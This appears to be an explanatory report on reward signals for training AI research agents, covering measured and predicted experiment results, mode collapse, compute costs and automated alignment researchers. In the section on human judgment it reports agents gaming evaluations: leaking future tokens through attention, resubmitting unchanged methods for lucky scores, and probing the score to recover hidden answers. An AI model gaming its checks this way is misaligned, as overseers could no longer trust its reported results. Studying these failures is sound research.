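Sonnet 4.5 achieved the post-training result in the second round. It found that a simpler training rule beat GRPO in this setup, then tuned that rule's settings. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the pretraining result by combining several changes to the model's architecture and training. On the pretraining task, search with GPT-5 did much better than sampling the same number of ideas without feedback, so the scores were useful feedback. But only Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

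The human comparison for post-training is the best entry from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem. Search's lead of 0.6 percentage points over that entry could easily come from choosing the best of 500 noisy results. A measured reward doesn't stop a model from surpassing people, but on pretraining, a problem that many people had already optimised, the human contest record was more than nine times faster than the solution from ten rounds of search.

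### Training on measured results

Search leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anything the model learns is lost once the record of earlier results is gone. To see whether a model could learn to propose better ideas, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, with GRPO. They used groups of 256 ideas for the post-training task and 128 for the pretraining task. Running a whole group at once took 256 GPUs for post-training and 1,024 for pretraining, where each experiment needed eight.

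The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds of post-training ideas and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds of pretraining ideas. The highest reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The policy could have raised its averages just by proposing ideas that failed less often, without proposing better ones. The unmodified code scores 0.480 on post-training and 1/3.255 = 0.307 on pretraining, and even the final averages were below these baselines because failed runs lower them. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, the averages would imply that the share of successful runs rose from 53% to 71% on post-training and from 63% to 80% on pretraining.

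The policy's reasoning before each idea became much shorter during training. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning went with more complicated ideas.

The policy also underwent mode collapse, meaning that it narrowed to a few safe outputs. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining proposals used one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard normalisation layer with another or averaging the model's recent checkpoints (saved copies of its parameters). That number had risen to 119 of 128 by round 68.

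### Why average reward favours safe ideas

GRPO trains the policy to increase its average reward over everything it might propose. On the pretraining task, a failed run lowers the reward far more than a better idea can raise it. The best solution from search had a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318, while a trivial change that always runs and matches the baseline gets 0.307. An idea as good as the best one would therefore have to run successfully about 96% of the time (0.307/0.318) to match the trivial change's average reward. For post-training, the same calculation gives about 69% (0.480/0.694).

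A developer could reward only improvement over the baseline, so that trivial changes and failures both receive zero reward. This would remove the penalty for risk, but many more rewards would be zero, which would bring back the problem of sparse rewards.

Even a well-scaled average can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a cautious policy's proposals all produce a gain of 1, while an ambitious policy produces a gain of 20 one time in fifty and otherwise nothing. The cautious policy's average is 1 and the ambitious policy's is 0.4, so training on the average prefers caution. But a research team can test a batch, keep the best result and discard the rest. In a batch of 128, the ambitious policy has a

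1 − 0.98¹²⁸ = 92%

chance of finding at least one gain of 20. Si and colleagues make the same argument when they say that one breakthrough matters more than many safe ideas with a high average.

How much more the maximum matters depends on how many ideas the team can test. With only three experiments, the ambitious policy has a 6% chance of finding anything, and the cautious one looks much better. The maximum is the right target when the budget covers many experiments, but the success rate of individual proposals matters again when it covers only a few.

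### Remedies for mode collapse

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. They added earlier ideas and results to the prompt, rewarded longer outputs, and penalised ideas that shared too many words with those from the previous round. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking but didn't improve the total reward. The similarity penalty kept the ideas varied, but they didn't perform markedly better than those in the original run. The team stopped these attempts early, so the results don't rule out a benefit from longer training.

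Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that insufficient exploration is only part of the problem. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses directly from a list of outcomes. If p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, then for any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

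Suppose two ideas are equally good and better than the alternatives, but the policy proposes one 40% of the time and the other 10%. The right-hand side is then 0.4a − 0.1a = 0.3a, which is positive, so the more common idea gains further on the other. The policy then samples it more often, which reinforces it further.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the fraction of its group that has the same outcome. An idea that makes up 32 of 128 proposals has its reward multiplied by 4, and one that appears once has it multiplied by 128. In theory, the policy ends up proposing each outcome in proportion to its reward. Sinha and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, puzzles with several valid hypotheses, and molecule generation, where it reduced collapse without hurting performance. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) pursues the same goal for continuous outcomes.

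Applying this to research ideas would be harder because someone has to decide when two differently worded proposals count as the same idea. Proportional sampling also does little to favour the best ideas if the rewards are close together. With the pretraining rewards above, the policy would propose the best solution only about 4% more often than a trivial change that matched the baseline, so its proposals would be more diverse but show hardly any taste.

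Another approach is to stop the policy from forgetting successes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduced problems with several correct answers, such as colouring a graph, and counted the different solutions a model produced. For one 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reduced this diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons. The paper's remedy is to store one example of each correct solution the policy finds and train on all the stored examples equally, so a solution found once gets as much weight as one found a thousand times. This improved both accuracy and diversity. However, the problems again had clearly defined answers, and replaying old successes protects a good idea only after the policy has found it.

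*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test on research proposals. Its method, LM2LM, gives a bonus to less common kinds of change. In real experiments, both the average proposal and the best of four improved. The rewards were mostly predicted rather than measured, though, so the result doesn't show that the bonus would prevent collapse under a fully measured reward.

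### What it costs to run every proposal

Lin and colleagues also estimate what training would cost if every reward came from a real experiment. Their target is a model with 486 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens (pieces of words), which takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. A modest reinforcement learning run might have 100 updates, each with 32 research situations and eight proposals per situation:

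100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At the $14.208 per GPU-hour that they use elsewhere, the total cost is $16.4 million, or $639 per proposal. The target is tiny by current standards. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so increasing both tenfold makes each run cost about a hundred times as much. The last two rows of the table scale up the estimate this way, assuming the same price and efficiency.

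| Target model and training text | GPU-hours per proposal | Cost per proposal | Cost of 25,600 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 45 | $639 | $16 million |
| 4.9 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 4,500 | $64,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 49 billion parameters, 800 billion tokens | 450,000 | $6.4 million | $164 billion |

A large laboratory could run the experiments in the first row. If each experiment uses eight GPUs, a batch of 256 occupies 2,048 GPUs for 5.6 hours, and 100 batches in sequence take 23 days. Those GPUs are about 2% of a 100,000-GPU cluster, a size the largest developers already have. The experiments in the second row would occupy the whole cluster for 48 days, and those in the third would take 13 years.

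Smaller experiments take much less compute. Si and colleagues, a university group, ran 68 rounds of pretraining ideas, which took 8,704 experiments and at most 29,000 GPU-hours, about a fortieth of Lin's estimate. So the compute required doesn't prevent developers from training on measured results, but it limits them to small experiments, which are useful only if their results hold for larger models.

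Mode collapse also wastes much of the money. By the last round, 93% of the pretraining experiments tested variations on the same two ideas, so they can't have produced much new information. At Lin's price per proposal, those 119 experiments would have cost about $76,000. A policy that avoided repetition could get more information from the same budget, even if its average reward were lower.

### Automated researchers scored by outcomes

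Some problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, also have measurable outcomes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave one of them to AI agents at Anthropic in 2026. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker model that makes mistakes. It imitates the future situation in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

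(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap means scoring 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 means scoring 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing what they found. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their lead may come from fitting the test data. But their best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that they hadn't used to develop it. Another successful method failed on coding, and one of the top methods gave no significant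 gain when tried at production scale.

The nine agents also soon concentrated on a few approaches when they chose their own starting points, even though nobody was training them on the scores. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded research direction kept their ideas more varied, and they improved faster and finished with a better score. Wen and colleagues conclude that if taste is only a matter of final results, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity".

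A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), complicates this. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems.

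The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they, unlike the researchers, could learn from results. As Chen and colleagues point out, the agents' score is also biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements.

Their more informative comparison is between 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so human judgment about where to start added nothing measurable. But all the agents had a survey of published research and relied heavily on it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that built on published work.

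Giving the five agents different human ideas didn't help either, and broader exploration wasn't associated with better scores. The two studies' results may differ because the published work on these behaviours already contained good approaches, which makes variety less useful, while existing methods for weak supervision performed poorly. Chen and colleagues also forced some agents to propose more novel methods. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate behavioural audit they did much better on one behaviour and worse on another.

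Whether diversity can replace taste also depends on how much compute each experiment takes. Trying 150 methods at half a GPU-hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, so an agent can be wrong almost every time and still keep searching. At 45 GPU-hours each, the same search takes 6,750 GPU-hours and costs about $96,000 at Lin's price. The more compute experiments take, the more a researcher gains from knowing which ones to skip. Neither Anthropic study trained its agents on the results, so the agents' success is evidence that measured scores can guide a search, but not that training on those scores improves a model's taste.

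### The human judgment that remains

An execution reward is free of human judgment on the weak reading, since the 8,704 pretraining ideas needed no human ratings. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the bottleneck argument, that a workable reward must draw on human judgment, although so far the execution reward has raised only the average. Training went wrong because of what it rewarded, not because the rewards were too sparse to learn from, since most ideas ran.

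People still choose the task and the metric. Si and colleagues picked problems with established baselines and measures of success. Chen and colleagues checked each benchmark extensively and scored methods on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. They found that optimising a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They note that agents have nothing to optimise when a dangerous behaviour is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

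The rules against cheating require judgment too. During early development of the pretraining task, models repeatedly changed the attention mechanism in ways that let the network see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then locked the evaluation settings and made the network predict one word at a time. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

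Applying some rules requires knowing what the research is for. On a coding dataset, Wen's agents wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which were correct. This would be excellent practice in ordinary software work, but it defeated the purpose of the research, which was to learn how to train a model when no such check exists. A person had to distinguish this from a legitimate method because the difference could not be seen in the score.

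Other agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment. Designing a task can therefore take many human decisions rather than one, because each new loophole requires more. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them.

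## Predicted experiment results as the reward

Testing every proposal in a modest training run would cost about $16 million, even with a small target model. A cheaper option is to predict each result from earlier experiments and use the prediction as the reward. The predictor is still a reward model, but it learns from experimental measurements instead of human ratings.

A predictor can serve as the reward only if it ranks a policy's proposals better than chance and keeps doing so as training changes what the policy proposes. Most studies of prediction have tested only the first condition.

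### Predicting which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Each pair of ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, came from a conference paper that had tested both on the same benchmarks. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. A language model summarised each idea without its results. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended in June 2024. The system could also search for papers from before that date.

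The fine-tuned model picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning did so in about 52%, and the other frontier models of the time scored about the same. These lower scores may slightly understate the models' ability, because an answer again counted only if the model gave it in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25% rather than 50%.

Experts also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair for about nine minutes. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29, a gap small enough that luck may account for some of it. Choosing the best researcher on each topic with hindsight would have given 27 correct pairs. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not much above the 69% expected if all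 five had tossed coins.

The most relevant test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better one in 21 of them, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and a predictor that always picked the baseline would score well if most of the new ideas failed. Wen and colleagues suggest using the system as a reward model, but they didn't train a policy with it.

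They did look for superficial features that a policy could exploit. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing idea didn't mislead the system much. They also had a language model suggest 289 features that the system might be biased towards. On average, accuracy was 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. Two of the clearer biases were towards complex ideas and specialised ones. A bias of that size is tolerable in a filter, but reinforcement learning would push the policy towards complexity whether or not complexity made the ideas better.

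A much smaller model can make similar predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two ideas would do better on a particular benchmark, using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. The best model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering reached 71.35%. It was fine-tuned on example explanations before reinforcement learning, because with reinforcement learning alone the model learned to get the reward with incomplete reasoning.

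The 77.1% probably overstates how well the model would rank one policy's proposals. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, which are the comparisons training needs most. Leaderboard entries also come from different papers, so an entry may have won because it used a larger model or more data. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing ideas within a paper. Both datasets rely on published work, which contains few failed ideas.

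### Predicting from experimental records

A laboratory's own logs include failed experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research environments covering pretraining, post-training and inference (running a finished model). The experiments took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. A research world model takes a description of the environment, a proposed change, and earlier experiments with their results, then predicts how much the change would improve the score. The records go into the prompt, so using them requires no training.

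Wang and colleagues tested the predictions by comparing the predicted order of the proposed changes with the real order. Their measure, the Spearman rank correlation, is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With Claude Opus 5 as the world model, the average correlation over five environments was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same environment. Records from other environments alone also raised the average across five pretraining environments, from 0.63 to 0.73.

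The better rankings also led to better choices. When the world model chose three experiments out of sixteen, records from the same environment reduced the average loss from missing the best candidate by 58%. Records from other environments reduced it by 52%, but made no improvement in one of the five environments.

Having the records mattered more than the choice of language model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one pretraining environment and found correlations from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Without records, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89. If other environments behave the same way, prediction is limited mainly by the supply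 of measured results, which a developer can increase by using compute to run more experiments.

Records from another environment can mislead a predictor that ignores how the environments differ. Variants of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters, had mostly helped in other environments. A simple statistical method that averages the most similar past results therefore predicted that one variant would improve NanoChat, a small open-source language model, by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). But NanoChat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, given no records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

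A developer with enough logs can also train a predictor. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine learning competitions, more than half of which had crashed when run. The model reads a new program and predicts what running it would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. Its prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. On three competitions left out of training, it matched 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best model without this training, so most of its advantage came from having trained on the same competitions.

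Ko and colleagues used the predictions to guide a search, not to train a policy. Their agent compares several programs by predicted output and runs the chosen one only if the predictor's confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new record. Skipping the other runs saved 30% to 40% of the execution time without clearly hurting the results.

### How much of a result is predictable

No predictor can foresee the luck in a single run. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much error this luck accounts for, using 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had proposed for their benchmark. The model under test read the task, the proposed experiment and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, then predicted the new score. The error was

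scaled error = |predicted score − measured score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores

with a cap of 2. If an attempt's score had typically moved by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that missed by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5.

Predicting that the score would stay where it was gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random seeds to find the lowest achievable error, or floor. They calculated that even a predictor that knew every experiment's true average would have an error of about 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that floor, which puts their error near 0.41. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate from the trend that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, give or take about a year. Their floor accounts for random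 variation in training and scoring but not for differences in how the coding model implements the same description, so the real floor is higher and models are closer to it than these figures suggest.

This floor matters less for a reward than for a forecast. A predictor that estimates the average result leaves out the luck of any single run, so a perfect one would give a less noisy reward than running each experiment once. The danger is consistent errors, which training can exploit.

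### How LM2LM turns predictions into rewards

Lin and colleagues built their method, LM2LM, around a research world model. The proposer is the policy, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The builder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, turns proposals into working code. The world model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, stays frozen and reads past experiments in its prompt.

Each task gives the proposer a small language model with a standard training recipe and asks for a change that would lower its loss. The gain is the loss under the standard recipe minus the loss after the change. Lin and colleagues first ran 100 experiments to give the world model some records, and training then went as follows:

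1. The proposer reads a task and a short history of earlier proposals with their results, and writes eight new proposals.
2. The world model predicts the gain from each proposal.
3. A formula converts the predictions into rewards for an update similar to GRPO.
4. After 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, the builder runs 31, 38 and 31 of the proposals that the world model currently rates highest. Their measured gains join the records.

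The formula starts by putting all tasks on a common scale:

r = predicted gain / τ, kept between −6 and 6

Here τ is the larger of two quantities, the variation between repeated runs of the standard recipe and the typical spread of the predicted gains on that task. A predicted gain of 0.010 with a τ of 0.004 gives r = 2.5. Without the scaling, tasks with large gains would dominate training, and without the limits a single wild prediction could. The final reward R then depends on what the proposer wrote:

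- For a valid new proposal, R is r plus a bonus that is larger when fewer of the eight proposals make the same kind of change.
- For a repeat of the standard recipe or an earlier proposal, R is 1 less than the lowest reward among the group's valid proposals.
- For a proposal that the builder can't implement, R is −6.

Lin and colleagues describe the risk with a simple identity:

average real gain = average predicted gain + average prediction bias

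The bias is the real gain minus the predicted gain, so it is negative when the world model overestimates the gain. Suppose training raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 2.5 while the bias goes from −0.2 to −2.2. The reward has increased fivefold, but the real gain is still 0.3. Training uses only the prediction, so the problem would not show up in the reward.

If the world model overrates all eight proposals by the same amount, the group's average rises by that amount and every advantage stays the same, so a constant bias is harmless. Training goes wrong when the model overrates some proposals more than others.

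The 200 real experiments, including the original 100, used about $39,000 of GPU time, or about $195 each. The world model scored roughly 24,600 proposals for about $860, or under four cents each.

### What the trained policy could do

Lin and colleagues tested the policy on ten tasks kept out of training. Most involved ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, and the rest involved diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes. Every model wrote four proposals for each of 78 research situations, and the builder ran them all. The table gives the real gains in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both are units of prediction error.

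| Proposer | Ordinary models: average gain | Ordinary models: best of four | Diffusion models: average gain | Diffusion models: best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | −4.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 7.1 | 9.9 |

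On average, the trained policy wrote better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the model whose predictions were its reward. Judging a proposal seems to be easier than writing one, as it is for human raters. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the 300 recorded proposals lowered its average for ordinary models to −12.2, and using only the successful ones lowered it to −23.0.

The trained policy's lead was less consistent than the averages suggest. It beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of the situations involving ordinary models, and much of its lead in the average came from very large gains on the Qwen3 family. Without that family, its average was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, its average gain was slightly negative, and it lost to GPT-6 Sol with records in all 17 situations. There was little to gain on NanoChat, however, since no method improved it by much more than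 the normal variation between runs.

To see whether the policy had learned more than facts about particular models, Lin and colleagues retrained it without any Qwen3 tasks or records. Its average gain on Qwen3 was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. This is good evidence of transfer, but it comes from only 12 situations. It also shows transfer only to a new architecture and recipe, because the Qwen3 models used the same training text and evaluation as two of the families in training.

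### What happens when the records stay fixed

Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose world model kept its original 100 records throughout. They extended both runs to 128 steps and carried out the policies' proposals on held-out tasks to compare predictions with real results. The first row of the table shows how closely the predicted and real advantages agree in direction, where 1 is full agreement, 0 is none, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The second row shows the share of pairs that the world model ranked correctly.

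| | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

With fixed records, the world model became worse than chance at identifying the better proposals. Of the proposals that training encouraged, the share below their group's real average rose from 18% at step 16 to 55% at step 128, so the policy was by then being trained to prefer worse proposals.

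Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because training selects for the world model's mistakes. Suppose the world model gives one bad change a reward of +1 when its real value is −1.5, and correctly values every other proposal somewhere between −1 and +0.5. If one proposal in a group of eight uses the bad change, the world model gets the 7 comparisons involving it wrong and the other 21 right, for an accuracy of 75%. But the bad change always has the highest predicted reward, so the policy proposes it more often. Once it makes up half the group, the world model gets 16 comparisons wrong and only 6 right, so its accuracy falls to 27% even though the world model hasn't changed.

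In another test, Lin and colleagues had the world model score the proposals of the policy trained with updated records, once using those records and once using the original ones. At step 96, it ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 46% with the original ones. The proposals were identical, so the new results must have made the difference.

Updating the world model also reduced its overestimates. At step 96, the fixed-record world model's predictions were about 2.0 too high on the reward scale, while the updated model's were 0.85 too high. A fourth round of real experiments reduced the updated model's overestimate to 0.17 by the end.

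### Why the top-rated proposals are the ones to run

A change like the one in the calculation above occurred in the NanoChat tasks. It altered how much text the model processes before each parameter update. None of the original 100 records covered this change, and the world model predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real reward on held-out tasks was about −1.46. At the start, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals used the change. When the records stayed fixed, that share reached 79% by step 64.

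With LM2LM, the world model's high predicted reward for the change put it near the top of the list for testing. The first round of real experiments included seven proposals that used the change, and five of them did worse than the standard recipe. The world model then predicted a reward of −1.66, and the change fell to 8% of the policy's NanoChat proposals by step 64. The policy's average gain on NanoChat ended at −1.9, compared with −10.8 with fixed records.

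Lin and colleagues compared this with choosing the same number of proposals at random. Random selection missed the harmful change in the first round, and by step 48 the policy was using it in 80% of its NanoChat proposals. Random selection caught the change in the second round, but by then the policy had spent much of its training on it.

Random choices can also mislead the world model. One random test tried a replacement for part of the attention mechanism in OLMo, another family of small models, and it happened to improve the result on that task by 1.4%. The world model began to reward the replacement, and by step 96 it made up 53% of the policy's proposals on held-out OLMo tasks, where it made the models worse on average. A misleading success does more damage when the proposal had a low rating than when it already had a high one, because it can raise the rating and later random tests may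 not check that proposal again.

The average gain on ordinary models was 17.1 with top-rated choices and 10.8 with random ones. However, a version that received 100 extra random records before training and no updates afterwards reached 14.8, so a broader set of records at the start may provide much of the benefit.

Testing only top-rated proposals catches ideas that the world model overrates, but ideas that it wrongly rates low are never tested, and training also teaches the policy to stop proposing them. Ko and colleagues address a similar problem in their search by giving extra credit to programs whose outcomes are uncertain. In one comparison, this raised the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards from the 39th percentile to the 45th.

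### Correcting the scores instead of the records

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, developed a related method, WMRL, at about the same time. It trains agents that write and run whole programs for machine learning tasks. A world model built on the same language model as the agent predicts the score of each program, and about 10% of the groups also get real scores. Yang and colleagues treat a prediction as

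predicted score = real score + bias + noise

where noise averages out over repeated predictions and bias doesn't. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the distance between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most the sum of a term that shrinks with training, a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and a term that grows with the noise. Smaller updates reduce the effect of noise. Neither smaller updates nor more training reduces the effect of bias, so it sets a floor.

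WMRL corrects the bias by comparing predicted with real scores and fitting a curve that never slopes downwards. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 usually earn 0.6, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.6. To reduce the effect of noise, it gives the groups with real scores more weight:

weight = 1 + current squared error / squared error at the end of a warm-up period

These groups therefore count double when the warm-up ends, and triple if the squared error later doubles. Training was three to four times faster throughout than with real execution, and the results were at least as good.

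The curve can't reverse the order of two programs, so it can't repair a world model that ranks them in the wrong order. If higher predictions went with lower real scores, the best available curve would be flat. All programs in a group would then get the same corrected score, so only the groups with real scores would train the policy. This is safer than learning from reversed rankings, but LM2LM's new records can restore the right order.

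LM2LM also needs far fewer real experiments than WMRL. Running 10% of 25,600 proposals at $639 each would cost about $1.6 million, so WMRL is better suited to tasks where each run is cheap. Lin and colleagues didn't use WMRL as a baseline, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods' performance.

### The human contribution to a predicted reward

Predicted rewards count against the second premise of the bottleneck argument, which holds that rewards without human judgment are too sparse, slow or noisy. In LM2LM, every valid proposal received a graded score without the delay of a training run, and no researcher rated any proposals. The world model learned from human writing, which includes many opinions about which methods work, but the weak reading allows that.

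The method still depends on real experiments, which become expensive as the target model grows. At the scaled-up prices given earlier, 200 runs would cost about $13 million for a 4.9-billion-parameter target and $1.3 billion for a 49-billion-parameter one. Prediction reduces the number of runs more than a hundredfold, but it doesn't make each run cheaper. Larger targets would also need records that apply at their scale, and the evidence for transfer between environments comes only from small models.

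People also decided what the policy could propose. Lin and colleagues curated a library of possible changes to a training recipe, including 40 entries for ordinary language models. Each entry gives a hypothesis, the expected effect, the evidence for it and the allowed settings. The policy could combine these changes, choose numerical values and suggest new variants of some settings, but it couldn't change the training data, model size or evaluation. The researchers also chose the goal, which was always lower loss.

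The reward also scores each proposal only by its immediate gain, so an experiment that only explains why earlier attempts failed earns no more than a change that does nothing useful. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individual proposals, not whole research campaigns. Their policy learned which change to try next on a fixed problem, which is part of experimental taste, but the reward gave no credit for planning a series of experiments.

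## The capability of the finished model as the reward

A lower loss on a small test model helps a developer only if the same change improves the large model it plans to release. The most direct reward for AI research would therefore be the capability of the finished model. The policy would make the research choices, the developer would train a full-size model using those choices, and the model's benchmark scores would be the reward. Si and colleagues did this on a small scale, rewarding proposals based on the loss of a 124-million-parameter model.

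Forecasts of a fast takeoff also depend on how good the finished models are. By the end of the AI 2027 scenario, AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. *When Decades Become Days* shows how smaller gains could multiply to that figure: choosing experiments that teach ten times more, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). Choosing and interpreting experiments are part of research taste, so taste would contribute a factor of 50. That factor matters only if what researchers learn from small experiments makes the finished models better.

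Unfortunately, this is also the hardest reward to learn from, because it is sparse, slow and noisy at once.

### Few models, and little information from each

The modest training run described earlier needed scores for 25,600 proposals. If each score required a finished large model, a developer that finished ten a year would take 2,560 years. Testing each model on a hundred benchmarks wouldn't help much, because all hundred scores would reflect the same set of research choices.

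Each reward may also carry very little information. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". On a mathematics problem, he explains, a model may try hundreds of solutions and check the final answers. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including the wrong turns.

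Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put numbers on the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from, at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of training. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A task that a model can only pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long the attempt. If p is the chance of passing, the information is

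−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Ord estimates that the longest tasks take about a million tokens per attempt, so reinforcement learning on them offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

The problem is even worse for research projects. Suppose a project contains fifty yes-or-no choices, with both answers equally likely to be right each time. Specifying all the right answers takes 50 bits. If each finished model can only pass or fail, it provides at most one bit, so the developer needs at least fifty models, even with no noise and perfectly designed tests. At ten models a year, that would take at least five years.

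Ord himself is careful about how much follows. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and neither kind of training need reach its limit. A graded score can also carry more than one bit. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Noise gives a reason to agree with him. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, a measured score carries

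½ log₂(1 + S²/N²) bits

where S is the typical spread of the true scores and N is the typical noise. That comes to 3.3 bits when the spread is ten times the noise, and half a bit when they are equal.

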